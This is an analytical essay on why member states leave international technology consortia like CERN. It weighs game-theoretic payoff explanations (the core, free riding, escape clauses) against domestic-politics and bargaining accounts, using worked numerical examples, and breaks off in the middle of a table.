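# Why Members Leave International Technology Consortia: Coalition Payoffs or Domestic Politics

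## What counts as an exit, and what each explanation predicts

In May 2009 Austria's science minister, Johannes Hahn, proposed that Austria leave CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twenty European states then jointly funded and governed. According to Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009), he cited a tight budget, and his ministry planned to spend the money on research grants and five smaller international projects. Eleven days later the Social Democratic chancellor, whose party shared power with Hahn's, blocked the plan, and Austria stayed.

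Austria's proposal to leave CERN fits two different explanations of why states leave shared projects. Austria may have found a better use for its money elsewhere, in which case the other members might have persuaded it to stay by offering better terms. Or a budget squeeze at home may have pushed a minister to cut the largest item he could find, largely regardless of CERN's merits.

An international technology consortium, such as CERN, is a project that several states pay for and control together under an agreement. Other consortia build fusion reactors, fighter aircraft and rockets. States join because the project costs too much for one of them or because they want to avoid duplicating work. In return for paying its share, each member usually gets access, contracts for its firms and a vote. Most systematic research on leaving, however, covers formal intergovernmental organisations, which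 have at least three member states, a founding treaty and a permanent secretariat. CERN fits this definition, but aircraft programmes that defence ministries run under a memorandum often do not, so applying the research to consortia requires some care.

### Exit and its lesser forms

An exit is a member's completed withdrawal, dated to the day it gives up its vote, its seat at meetings and its duty to pay. An article on the political science website Good Authority describes the steps: a government threatens to leave, announces that it will, goes through a waiting period, leaves, and in many cases comes back. The political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, put the usual waiting period at six months to a year, but it can be longer. In 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural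 and scientific agency, on 31 December 2026, so its withdrawal does not count as an exit until that date.

A threat is a statement that a government may leave unless something changes. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of NATO over how the allies shared costs. The other members sped up spending increases they had agreed to in 2014, and the United States stayed.

A reversed announcement goes further than a threat because the government has given formal notice and started the waiting period for withdrawal. The United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which national postal services deliver each other's mail. It won lower costs for itself and rescinded the notice before the waiting period ended. Threats and announcements are easy to confuse, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite the postal case as a threat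 in one passage and as an announcement in another.

A member that withholds its contribution is still a member, as the United States has been while delaying or skipping its dues to UN bodies. Reduced participation covers less visible steps, such as sending junior officials to meetings, dropping out of one sub-project or ordering fewer aircraft than promised. Suspension does not count as an exit here, because the other members force the state out and the causes are different (often a coup).

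A dataset that pools all of these will consist mostly of threats, because threats far outnumber departures (by one estimate, about nine in ten are never carried out). Whatever explains threats will then seem to explain leaving. Counting only completed exits leaves out threats that won concessions and kept the member in. An analyst who does this sees only the bargains that failed, and may conclude too readily that concessions do not keep members from leaving.

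Announced exits that are later reversed are also hard to code. The Austrian proposal is evidence that budget squeezes drive members out if an analyst codes it as an exit, but evidence that a membership survived a squeeze if it is coded as a stay. At the time, the minister had told CERN that he wished to end Austria's membership at the end of 2010, and CERN's governing council had made no decision (CERN, 2009).

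Counting arrears as exits biases a test towards domestic causes, because a finance ministry short of cash can miss a payment without anyone in the government wanting to leave. But ignoring arrears can exclude members that do want to leave. Such a member may stop paying instead if its exit cost (penalties, forfeited investment and damage to reputation) is high.

The number of exits varies severalfold depending on the definition. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find 387 withdrawals from formal organisations between 1914 and 2022. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) covers treaties as well as organisations, and its count exceeds 1,500 for 1945 to 2004 alone, as cited in *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* (Weyrauch, 2021).

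### Three explanations

The payoff explanation comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which groups form and how they divide what they gain. A state compares its payoff from the consortium with its outside option, the best it could do after leaving, such as a national programme, a place in a rival project, or spending the same money on something else. Its slack is the amount by which its present payoff exceeds the outside option, after the exit cost is subtracted from that option. A member with plenty of slack will tolerate a cost overrun or a lost vote, but one with almost none will leave when a better offer arrives or its share of the bill rises.

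Groups of members have outside options too. Three states that could build nothing alone might be able to build a smaller reactor together, so they might leave as a group even if each would be worse off leaving alone. The core is the set of divisions of the joint gain under which no group of members could do better by leaving together. For some projects the core is empty, so some group would gain by leaving however the members share costs and contracts.

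The domestic explanation attributes an exit to a change inside the member state. A domestic shock, such as an election, a budget crisis or a new minister, changes what the government wants or can pay, and it gives up its membership even though the project runs no worse than before and nobody has made a better offer. Moravcsik's *Taking Preferences Seriously* makes the general argument that ideas, interests and institutions within a society shape what its government wants from other states. Canada is a fairly pure example. In the early 2010s, after passing an austerity budget, it left the UN World Tourism Organization, the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Exhibitions Bureau, and saved the money.

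On the bargaining explanation, a state leaves, or threatens to, in order to change the terms. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, argue that members first use "voice", which covers debate, votes and backroom deals. If voice fails, they turn to brinkmanship, hoping the others will change the rules rather than lose a member. This tactic should appeal to members with high preference divergence, whose policy positions have moved away from those of the rest, because they tend to lose arguments inside the organization. It should also appeal to states in decline, which have more leverage now than they will later. The majority can use threats too. Slapin (2009), in *Exit, Voice, and Cooperation*, counts exclusion among the sources of bargaining power, because the majority can threaten to shut out a member that blocks change.

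Bargaining depends on outside options, since a member with nowhere to go is bluffing and the others may know it. Under the payoff explanation, the member would rather be outside, whereas under the bargaining explanation it would rather be inside on better terms. A completed exit under the bargaining explanation therefore means that the tactic failed, or at least has not worked yet. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also wrote the Good Authority article, so much of the support for the bargaining explanation comes from one pair of researchers and one dataset.

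| | Better outside options | Domestic shock | Bargaining move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | After an alternative improves, or the member's share of costs rises or of benefits falls | Soon after an election, budget crisis or change of minister, whatever the state of the project | After demands made inside the consortium have failed, and while the member still has leverage |
| **Who leaves** | Members with little slack, such as those that could build the thing alone or join a rival | Members whose politics or finances have changed, including some that gain a good deal from the project | Members at odds with the rest whose departure would hurt the others, especially members losing power |
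| **Alone or in groups** | In groups where several members could do better together, otherwise alone | Alone, though one government may leave several bodies at once | Usually alone, unless several members share a grievance |
| **Do better terms keep them?** | Yes, if the new terms beat the outside option | Often not, unless the terms relieve the pressure at home, for example by deferring payments | Yes, since better terms were the aim |
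| **Do they return?** | If the alternative disappoints or the project improves | When the government or the budget changes | When the others concede, or the leaver finds that it overreached |

Some rows of the table separate the explanations better than others. Group departures do not clearly favor the payoff explanation, because other causes can also produce them. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states left by 2017, including France, Portugal, Belgium and Denmark. The loss of a large contributor may have made membership worth less to the remaining states, which would fit the payoff explanation. The states that left may instead have shared a grievance all along. Many European governments were also cutting spending in those years, and a common domestic shock would produce much the same list of departures.

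Returns are about as hard to interpret as exits. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2003 and again in 2023. For both returns, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas mention reforms at the agency, but in 2003 the United States was also seeking international support over Iraq, and in 2023 it had a new president who did not want to cede influence to China. About half of all withdrawing states come back, so this problem affects many cases.

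The row on better terms is the most informative, if the concession can be dated and shown to answer the member's demand. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organisations, reports that institutional change around threats and exits often strengthens the organisation. The other members do respond, then, but this doesn't show whether their response keeps anyone in. Each case needs its own evidence of renegotiation, meaning a change of cost shares, work shares or rules made to keep a member.

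### Measuring payoffs before the exit

Suppose a state leaves a laser project, and an analyst concludes that it must have had a better outside option. Another state stays, and the analyst concludes that its outside option must have been worse. Nothing could count against this explanation, because the analyst infers the payoffs from the same decisions they are meant to explain.

The other two explanations have the same weakness, though people notice it less. Elections, tight budgets and new ministers are so common that an analyst looking back will nearly always find one. Almost any outcome can also be described as bargaining, with a withdrawn threat as a successful bargain, an exit as a failed one and a return as a delayed one. The analyst therefore needs to set criteria for each explanation in advance. For domestic shocks, that means listing the kinds of event that count and including every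 occasion when such an event occurred and nobody left. For bargaining, it means identifying a demand that the member made of the others before it threatened to leave.

Testing the payoff explanation requires an estimate of slack that predates the exit and does not depend on it. In a consortium, an analyst might compare a member's contributions with the contracts and access it receives, find the price of the nearest substitute, or judge whether the member's industry could build the technology alone. Budget papers from before the dispute can help. All of these measures are imperfect, because prestige has no price and officials who expect to bargain have reason to understate what membership is worth to them. Hahn praised his five alternative projects when he proposed leaving, so his praise is weak evidence about Austria's outside option. Better evidence would be the cost of those projects and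 what Austrian scientists had thought of them a year earlier.

How leavers fared afterwards may also understate what a typical member would lose by leaving. *Exit from International Organizations* finds that states withdrawing from economic organisations suffer limited material losses on average. The paper had predicted this partly because states choose which bodies to leave and can replace some of what they lose.

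The large statistical studies use a proxy for payoffs. Weyrauch scored each country on its votes in the UN General Assembly and compared its score with the average of the other members of each organisation. If the country was more than one standard deviation from that average, he recorded an incentive to leave. This measure has the major advantage of being independent of the exit, but it isn't closely related to anything a consortium produces. Votes on disarmament are very weak evidence of how much a country values time on an accelerator, and Weyrauch calls for a more rigorous measure.

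Even this rough measure shows that many states stay despite being far from their fellow members year after year, a pattern that inferred payoffs would hide. Earlier models by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas covered between about 150,000 and 420,000 observations, with at most a few hundred withdrawals among them. Weyrauch asks why these distant members stay, and why other states leave without that incentive to do so.

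### Trigger and underlying condition

Perhaps members usually leave only when they have thin slack and also suffer a shock. A member can live with thin slack for decades, but a shock may then prompt it to leave, while a better-served member would stay. The payoff explanation and the domestic explanation can therefore both be true of one case, because they explain different parts of it.

Canada's austerity budget explains when it left, but not why it left only three of the many organisations it belonged to, since the budget affected all of them. Little slack in those three is the obvious candidate, though confirming it would require a measure of what each membership was worth to Canada beforehand. Austria was in a similar position in 2009. According to the ministry, CERN took 70 percent of the country's funding for international cooperation in the natural sciences, so cuts to that budget were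 likely to affect CERN.

The shock could be treated as part of the payoff, on the grounds that the new government values the project less. That may well be right, but the explanation becomes circular again unless somebody measures the new government's valuation before it decides. This approach also hides practical differences between shocks. A shock can make the same contribution harder to afford, in which case deferred payments may help. It can bring in a government with other goals, in which case they probably won't. Or it can move the decision to a different minister while the country as a whole gains as much from membership as before.

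A larger shock uses up more slack, and a large enough one could push out a member that was doing well. A single case therefore seldom shows which explanation is right, and comparisons across members are more informative. If payoffs matter, states with less slack should leave more often than others that suffer similar shocks. If domestic politics matters, states that suffer a shock should leave more often than others with similar slack, and both patterns could hold at once.

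Domestic politics can also keep a member in. Weyrauch studied democracies between 1965 and 2014 and found that coalition governments left organisations about as often as single-party ones. The ideological distance between the ministers responsible for foreign and economic affairs seemed to matter instead. When a country already had an incentive to leave, greater distance made exit less likely, presumably because one side could block the other. Greater distance made exit more likely when the country had no such incentive, which he reads as a small party getting its way while few people were paying attention. These results come from a conference draft and did not appear when he measured the distance across all the coalition's parties, so they deserve only modest weight. The finding about blocked exits does match what happened in Vienna, where withdrawal from CERN needed a unanimous vote and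 the chancellor's ministers would not agree.

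## Theory: when a member or group gains by leaving

Cooperative game theory treats each state as a single actor with one valuation of the project, so it leaves out ministers and the parties in a governing coalition. A theorist works out what every possible group of states could achieve on its own, then checks whether any division of the joint gain lies in the core, meaning that no state or group could do better by leaving.

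### The core

The calculation starts from the characteristic function. Let N be the full membership and S any group within it. Then v(S) is the total value, after costs, that the members of S could secure by themselves. Members can compensate each other in money, so only the group's total matters at this stage. A division of the joint gain gives each member a payoff, and the payoffs add up to v(N). If x(S) is the combined payoff of the members of S, the division lies in the core when

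x(S) ≥ v(S) for every group S.

If the members of a group S together receive less from the consortium than v(S), the total they could secure on their own, they can leave and divide v(S) so that each gets more than before.

The core can be empty without any shock. Suppose that each of three states would achieve nothing alone, any two could achieve 3/4, and all three together could achieve 1. Full membership is the most productive arrangement, but an equal split gives any two states only 2/3 between them, so they would gain by leaving. If the first two states instead insist on 3/8 each, the third gets 1/4. It can then offer the first 0.45 to leave with it and keep 0.30, which makes both better off. No division satisfies every pair. Each pair would need at least 3/4, so the payoffs of the three pairs would have to add up to at least 9/4. Each state belongs to two pairs, so that sum is twice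 the total payoff. The total would therefore have to be at least 9/8, but the three states achieve only 1.

Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley, working separately in the 1960s, turned this kind of sum into a general test. Imagine that each member can divide its time among several groups, and that group S runs for a fraction δ(S) of the time. The fractions are balanced if, for each member, those of the groups it belongs to add up to one. The core is non-empty if and only if

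Σ δ(S)·v(S) ≤ v(N) for every balanced set of fractions.

The condition is that no part-time schedule of smaller groups can produce more than everyone working together full time. In the three-state example, running each pair half the time produces 3 × 1/2 × 3/4, which is again 9/8. *Internal vs. core coalitional stability in the environmental externality game* (Tulkens 2014) outlines the proof, which uses the duality of linear programming. By duality, the smallest total that would satisfy all the groups at once equals the largest total that a part-time schedule could produce.

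When smaller groups can do nearly as well as the whole, it is hard to divide the gains so that no group would do better by leaving. In the extreme case, a project either works or doesn't, and any sufficiently large group can make it work. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) restate a known result for such games in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*. The core, which is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving, is empty unless some member is indispensable, and if there are indispensable members, the core gives them the entire gain. A consortium that could lose any one partner and carry on as before would always contain a group with a reason to drop somebody. This case overstates the problem, because real partners usually add something even when the others could manage without them, but it suggests that making a consortium able to survive one exit can make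 other exits more tempting.

### Three members and a facility

For example, three states, A, B and C, value a research facility at 60, 50 and 40. Building it costs 70, plus 10 for each member that takes part. Only members can use it. As in *Contributing or Free-Riding?* (Furusawa and Konishi 2011), a group's value is the sum of its members' benefits minus the cost. A group that would lose money doesn't build, so its value is zero.

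All three together gain 150 − 100 = 50. Suppose they share the cost of 100 in proportion to benefit, so that A pays 40, B pays 33.3 and C pays 26.7.

| Group | Benefit | Cost | v(S) | Payoff at these shares | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| C | 40 | 80 | 0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| A and B | 110 | 90 | 20 | 36.7 | 16.7 |
| A and C | 100 | 90 | 10 | 33.3 | 23.3 |
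| B and C | 90 | 90 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| All three | 150 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Every group's payoff is at least its v(S), so these cost shares lie in the core. C pays the least but still has the least slack, because it also benefits least from the facility. An analyst who looked only at contributions would expect A to complain first.

A group of members can gain by leaving even when no single member would. Suppose C had bargained its share down to 5, with A paying 52 and B paying 43. Each state still gains from membership, A by 8, B by 7 and C by 35. But A and B could build the facility without C for 90. If A paid 50 and B paid 40, each would gain 10. To prevent this, each member has to pay at least what its own participation adds to the cost, which for C is 10.

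A and B, the overcharged members here, are the ones who leave. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2015), in *Equity as a Prerequisite for Stability of Cooperation*, prove this more generally for a good that all countries pay for and enjoy. They measure a country's burden by how much of the good it would give up to pay nothing, which takes account of its income and tastes. If any group can do better by leaving an efficient agreement, then so can a group of all the countries whose burden exceeds some threshold. Their proof starts with any group that could gain by leaving, drops the countries that would need a subsidy to join it, and adds the outsiders that would willingly pay. This suggests that the likely leavers in a consortium are among the members that pay most relative to what they get and can afford, although the theorem applies only when the agreement is already outside the core.

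### When B's valuation falls

Now suppose an election or a budget crisis lowers B's valuation from 50 to a smaller number b, while the facility and the other two members stay the same. What happens to B's membership depends on how small b is.

If b is at least 33.3, B still gains from the old terms or breaks even. The shock reduces B's slack, but neither B nor any pair has a reason to leave. With an exit cost, b could fall somewhat further before B left.

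If b is at least 10 but below 33.3, the old terms fail because B would pay more than the facility is worth to it. Full membership still produces at least as much as any smaller group. All the members together gain b (100 + b in benefits minus 100 in cost), while A and C alone gain 10. A new core division therefore exists, in which B pays between 10 and b. If B paid less than 10, A and C would do better without it.

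If b is 20 and B now pays 15, A can pay 51 and C 34. The three states gain 9, 5 and 6, and no group can improve on that by leaving. Recalculating the shares with the original formula would also work here, since B would pay 16.7. As b falls, however, the formula fails slightly before the core becomes empty. Once b drops below about 11.1, the formula charges B less than the 10 that B adds to the cost, so only a negotiated share would hold the consortium together.

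If b is below 10, the total gain rises from b to 10 when B leaves, and A and C can run the facility as a pair. Better terms cannot keep the three together, because any split B would accept leaves too little for A and C.

A shock can therefore lead to no exit, an exit after failed renegotiation, or an efficient exit. If b falls from 50 to 40, B stays. If b falls to 20, B leaves only if the members fail to agree on new shares, and its exit then reduces the joint gain by 10. If b falls to 5, exit is efficient. Newspaper readers would see a new government followed by a withdrawal with either kind of exit, and could not tell the two apart without estimates of b and of what B adds to the cost.

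Renegotiation can fail even when the core is non-empty. At b = 20, A and C must together pay at least 80 instead of 66.7, and one of their parliaments may have capped its contribution. A and C also can't observe b, so a government in B that values the facility at 50 has an incentive to claim 20. If A and C suspect a bluff and refuse to pay more, they lose B if the claim was true. The bargaining range also narrows as b falls. B's payment must lie between 10 and b, so at b = 12 the range is only 2.

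### How far a consortium is from breaking

The core by itself gives only a yes or a no. Game theorists have two ways of turning it into a distance.

The least core is the set of divisions that are stable when every group that leaves must give up an amount ε. The value of ε is the smallest at which any stable division exists. In the example where any pair can achieve 3/4, ε is 1/12, because an equal split gives each pair 1/12 less than it could get by leaving. A penalty of that size for leaving would hold the three states together.

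When some division in the core leaves every group with slack, ε is negative, and its size is the slack of the worst-placed group under the most robust division. For the facility with b = 50, that slack is 15. C's slack and the slack of A and B as a pair add up to 30, so they cannot both exceed 15. Under the most robust division, C would pay 25, and A and B would pay 75 between them. The proportional shares leave the worst-placed group a slack of 13.3, which is close to the maximum of 15. At b = 20 the maximum falls to 5, and at b = 10 it reaches zero. A consortium can therefore become much more fragile while it still has a stable division and before anyone announces anything.

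The cost of stability expresses the same distance as a subsidy. Bachrach and colleagues imagine an outside sponsor that offers the members extra money only if nobody leaves. The cost of stability is the smallest payment that makes the core non-empty. In the pairs example it is 1/8, because the members need 9/8 and have 1. For the facility it is zero when b is at least 10 and 10 − b when b is lower. At b = 6, a sponsor could keep B in by paying 4, but the project itself would then gain only 6, compared with 10 if B left. The sponsor still has to judge whether holding the consortium together is worth the payment.

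The required subsidy can be large. Bachrach and colleagues show that if any two-thirds of a project's equally important members could secure its whole value, the subsidy must equal half that value. For projects in which merging groups never lowers their total value, they prove that the subsidy is at most (√n − 1) times the project's value, where n is the number of members. With nine members, this limit is twice the project's value.

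Both measures need a value for every possible group. Three members can form seven groups, but twenty members, as at CERN in 2009, can form more than a million. An analyst has to pick out the few that could plausibly build something, and the result is reliable only if that choice is sound.

### What the remaining members do

So far, a group's value has not depended on what others do after it leaves. That is reasonable for a facility that shuts out non-members, but less so if the results appear in open journals. In *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities* (1997), Chander and Tulkens argued that when one country's actions affect the others, the characteristic function has to reflect the behaviour of those outside the group. They studied cross-border pollution, where every country benefits when any country cuts its emissions.

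The gamma-core assumes that when a group leaves, the remaining members stop cooperating and each responds in the way that is best for itself. *The w-value* (2025) defines the value of leaving as the most the group can then obtain for its members. The gamma-core is the set of divisions of the total payoff that give every group at least this much. Older versions of the core assumed that the outsiders would punish the leavers, for instance by polluting as much as possible, which made leaving look worse than it probably is.

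Chander and Tulkens also proposed a division in which each country receives what it would have had without an agreement, plus a share of the joint gain proportional to the damage pollution does to it. Under mild conditions this division lies in the gamma-core. The proportional cost shares for the facility have the same structure, since each state would have had zero without the facility and receives a share of the 50 proportional to its benefit.

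The assumption matters a great deal once outsiders benefit. With b = 50 again, suppose a state that stays out still gets three-fifths of its valuation from the published results, provided the others build the facility. If B leaves and A and C build it together, B receives 30 without paying anything, compared with 16.7 as a member. If A and C separate after B leaves, neither can afford the facility alone, and B gets nothing. Under the gamma assumption, B's outside option is therefore zero, so the values in the table still hold and the proportional shares remain in the core.

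If B left, A and C could still gain 10 by building together and would gain nothing by giving up, so B may not believe that they would split up. If A left, however, B and C would only break even, and the project might well collapse. The gamma assumption is therefore more plausible when the others can't replace the departing member's contribution than when they can do without it.

The delta-core instead assumes that the remaining members stay together after an exit. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) compares it with the gamma-core in a model of firms with different production costs. In that model the gamma-core is never empty, but the delta-core is empty when there are very many firms, or when there are more than two and their costs are nearly equal. So the same project can pass or fail the core test depending on what is assumed about the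 remaining members.

Kóczy (2002), in *The Core in the Presence of Externalities*, has the remaining members play a similar game among themselves and settle on a core outcome of their own where one exists, rather than fixing the guess in advance. For the facility, this means that A and C keep building after B leaves, and B gets its 30. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) instead lets a leaving group attach probabilities to the ways the others might regroup. B would then leave if it thought A and C had more than about a 56 percent chance of carrying on, because its expected payoff outside would exceed 16.7.

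All of this assumes that a leaver gains when the others keep cooperating. When members sell what they build, a leaver may instead lose from the others' cooperation. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (Wolansky 2015) models sellers competing for a limited set of customers, and defines a group's value as what it earns when all the other sellers form a single group. A state that leaves an aircraft programme to sell its own aircraft may likewise prefer that its former partners stop cooperating.

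### Free riding, one leaver at a time

A member that leaves to enjoy the results without paying is a free rider. Unlike a member that leaves for a better project, it needs the consortium to survive its departure. It should therefore be fairly confident that the others will continue, and it has no reason to build a substitute.

Economists who study free riding mostly use a different test from the core. An agreement is internally stable if no single member would gain by leaving while the others stay, and externally stable if no single outsider would gain by joining. In the notation of Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, where π(i, S) is the payoff of state i when group S cooperates, internal stability requires

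π(i, S) ≥ π(i, S without i) for every member i.

The remaining members adjust their contributions after an exit but do not disband. If cooperation benefits outsiders, this is the mildest reaction a leaver could face. Leaving therefore looks more attractive than under the gamma-core, which assumes the harshest reaction, a complete break-up, and full membership usually fails.

With the facility that publishes its results, for example, B could get 30 by leaving and C could get 24. Keeping both would take 54, but the consortium has only 50, so no change in the cost shares can keep both in, even though full membership is still the best outcome for the three states together. A and B would probably build the facility together. Neither could free ride, because if one left, the other could not afford to build it alone. C would get its 24 from outside, and the three states would gain 44 in total instead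 of 50.

A and B might offer C slightly more than 24 to return, and they would still be better off than before. But once C had joined, B could leave and get 30. Furusawa and Konishi build this objection into a version of the core for public goods, which nobody can be excluded from using. They accept a division only if no member would gain by dropping out to free ride, and they disregard any rival proposal that would itself give a member reason to do so. At least one division always meets these conditions, but usually with too few contributors and too little of the good.

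The standard models of environmental agreements give even less hopeful results. When countries are identical, stable agreements either have few members or have many and achieve little beyond what countries would have done anyway. The economist Scott Barrett named this the paradox of cooperation. Finus and McGinty show that this result depends heavily on the countries being identical. They allow members to differ in benefits and costs, and let those that gain most pay the others. Each member then gets what it would have had as a free rider, plus a share of whatever remains. When benefits and costs are spread very unevenly, full membership can be stable and bring large gains. The results for identical countries are a poor guide to technology consortia, whose members tend to differ in size and industry.

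Consortia also choose whom to admit, whereas the basic models let any country join. Finus, Sáiz and Hendrix (2008), in *An empirical test of new developments in coalition theory*, note that any agreement that is stable under open membership is also stable when existing members vote on applicants, and that voting can stabilise other agreements as well. But a vote on admission only keeps outsiders from joining, so it does not stop B from leaving.

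Consortia can withhold much of what they produce, which is probably the more important protection. If the benefit to outsiders falls from three-fifths to a half, B needs 25 to stay and C needs 20. That leaves 5 for A, which is enough to keep A in if the project would end without it. Tulkens states the general condition that the sum of what each member could get by leaving alone must not exceed the joint gain. He also shows that in the pollution game, some division can satisfy both the gamma-core and internal stability as long as outsiders do not benefit too much. Free riding should therefore matter more for basic science, where anyone can read the papers, than for a fighter aircraft or a rocket. Even in basic science, a state that leaves may lose contracts for its firms and guaranteed time on the machine.

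### Does the core explain why states stay out?

Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, argues that the core is poorly suited to explaining real failures of cooperation. In the pollution game, only an agreement among all countries can lie in the core, and suitable payments can place it there. Finding full cooperation stable does little to explain the Kyoto Protocol, where, he notes, only 38 states accepted limits on their emissions and the United States withdrew its signature. He attributes this finding to the severe reaction that the gamma-core assumes. He also sees little value in using the core to describe what states should aim for, because economists hardly need reminding that full cooperation would be best. He credits the approach with identifying payments that weaken the incentive to free ride.

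Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, had already defended the gamma-core against criticism from Barrett. They argue that internal stability also rests on an odd assumption, that the remaining members tolerate a free rider and adjust to it. That may be sensible if the leaver is small. If it is important, they argue, the others do better to threaten a complete break-up, because a leaver that looks ahead will then stay and nobody has to carry out the threat. Barrett had objected that the threat isn't credible. Chander and Tulkens consider it rational for farsighted members, and they criticise his side for assuming that countries are identical. They also concede that neither approach explains much about how groups form.

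In *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, Tulkens had earlier named the two positions the "Small Stable Coalitions" thesis and the "Grand Stable Coalition" thesis. Numerical climate models have not settled the matter. Tulkens reports that core divisions for the whole world exist in these models, but often no internally stable ones do. Both results follow from what each side assumes about the reaction to an exit, and the models contain no evidence about how governments react.

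Finus has the stronger argument about explanation, at least for global public goods. If the gamma-core is never empty, it cannot distinguish the agreements that lose members from those that do not. The defenders still seem right about important members, and their point matters for consortia, where one partner may supply the site or a third of the money.

The criticism is also weaker for projects that can exclude outsiders. Whether their core is empty depends on costs and valuations that an analyst can try to estimate. If a member leaves even though a core division was available, something other than the size of the gains must explain it, such as a bluff that went wrong, a parliament that refused to pay more, or a minister acting on his own account. The core is more useful for sorting exits this way than for predicting them.

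Finus points out that models of membership assume that every member meets its obligations, while a separate set of models takes membership as given and is used to study who breaks the rules. Neither kind fits arrears well, because a state in arrears has stopped paying but is still a member.

He also notes that nearly all of these models treat a country as one player, whose representatives act like benevolent dictators in its interest. For the facility, b is therefore B's national benefit. Hahn's ministry faced a different calculation in 2009, because it paid CERN's fee from its own budget while the benefits of membership were spread across Austrian science and industry. A minister in that position can want to leave when b is 50.

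## Theory: models in which governments and budgets change

A rational-choice model can give each minister or party its own aims, rather than treating the state as one actor with fixed aims, and can let an election change who decides. It still assumes that everyone acts sensibly given what they want. Most models of this kind concern trade or environmental treaties rather than laboratories and aircraft, so their results apply only partly to technology consortia. But they can explain why a state leaves a project that still benefits it, which the core cannot do because it compares only national payoffs.

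### Two negotiations at once

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, divides international bargaining into two levels. At Level I, governments negotiate with each other. At Level II, each government seeks approval from the people at home who could block the deal. Putnam calls this approval ratification. The term covers parliamentary votes and also informal approval, such as the cooperation of a ministry or trade union whose help the agreement needs.

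A country's win-set is the set of Level I agreements that would gain the necessary majority at Level II. Domestic actors can only accept or reject a deal, because any amendment reopens the talks with the other governments. An agreement therefore has to lie in every country's win-set.

In the earlier example, A, B and C value the facility at 60, 50 and 40. It costs 100 with all three as members, and B pays 33.3. Suppose an election in B brings in a coalition in which one party counts only half of the facility's benefit, perhaps because most of the scientists who use it live where that party wins few votes. This party will approve a share of at most 25, so the old share now lies outside B's win-set, even though B as a country still gains 16.7 by paying it.

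The members could save the project by cutting B's share to 25 and having A and C cover the other 75, and the core contains such a division. But A and C also have win-sets. If A's parliament will approve no more than 42 and C's no more than 28, the three can raise only 95 of the 100 they need. Without B, A and C can raise 70 of the 90 they would need to continue as a pair, so the project closes. The three countries lose a joint gain of 50, although the facility and its rivals have not changed.

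A small win-set can also be an advantage. A negotiator whose parliament would clearly refuse a higher cost share may get a lower one. If the parliament would accept almost anything, the other members can press its negotiator for more. The same election in B could therefore make membership cheaper or lead to exit, depending on how much the other members can concede.

Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government prefers to break its promise, from involuntary defection, in which it wants to keep the promise but cannot get approval at home. Outsiders often struggle to tell the two apart, partly because a government that has changed its mind may blame its parliament. Involuntary defection also requires some uncertainty, since negotiators who knew every win-set would never propose a deal that somebody would reject. A consortium that runs for decades has plenty of uncertainty,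 because nobody knows who will sit in its members' cabinets fifteen years later.

Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices. The Germans and Japanese acted more than six months before Carter did, so he could have taken the benefits and done nothing, but he kept his promise. During the talks, the other leaders had worried more that he would be unable to deliver than that he would cheat.

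Each of these governments also contained a faction that already wanted the policy the foreigners were asking for and used the foreign pressure to win the argument at home. A science ministry might use a treaty commitment against a finance ministry in the same way, which would make membership last longer than the government's average enthusiasm suggests. One summit can't show how often factions use foreign pressure this way.

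Weyrauch applies the two-level framework to withdrawal by treating coalition partners as players who can veto it. He compares this with the rival argument that coalition partners feel freer to make an unpopular decision because they share the blame for it.

Whether vetoes keep a state in a consortium probably depends on what happens when decision-makers disagree. In 2009, Austria's membership of CERN continued unless the whole cabinet voted to end it, so Austria stayed when the cabinet was divided. If a parliament has to approve the contribution every year, the same division can stop the payments.

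### Breaking the rules for a price

A government under temporary pressure may want relief from its obligations without leaving the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models escape clauses, which let a country suspend its obligations for a while without violating the treaty.

The model has two governments that have agreed to keep tariffs low. In each period, domestic firms press each government for protection. The strength of this pressure is random, and nobody can foresee it. When it arrives, each government knows how much pressure it faces but not how much the other faces.

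Each government can then comply, raise its tariffs and pay an agreed price k, or raise them and pay nothing. If it pays, the other side does not retaliate, and both return to the agreement in the next period. If it raises tariffs without paying, cooperation ends for good.

Let g be what a government gains at home by breaking the rules this period. Without an escape clause, the agreement is sure to survive only if the largest possible g satisfies

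g < δ(P − N)/(1 − δ),

where P is the expected payoff per period with cooperation, N is the expected payoff without it, and δ is the weight the government puts on the next period relative to this one. The right-hand side is the value of future cooperation, and a single shock larger than this ends the agreement.

With an escape clause, a government is indifferent between paying to stay and defecting for good at a critical price K. It complies when the shock, g, is small. It abandons the agreement only if g and the price of using the clause, k, are both larger than K. When k is below K, a government facing even an enormous shock pays to use the clause and stays in the agreement.

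A consortium could use the same device by letting a member skip a year's contribution for a price. Suppose K is 20, and skipping is worth 2 to the member's government in a normal year, 10 in a budget squeeze and 30 in a severe crisis.

| Price of skipping | Normal year (gain 2) | Budget squeeze (gain 10) | Severe crisis (gain 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skips | Skips | Skips |
| 5 | Contributes | Skips | Skips |
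| 15 | Contributes | Contributes | Skips |
| 25 | Contributes | Contributes | Leaves |

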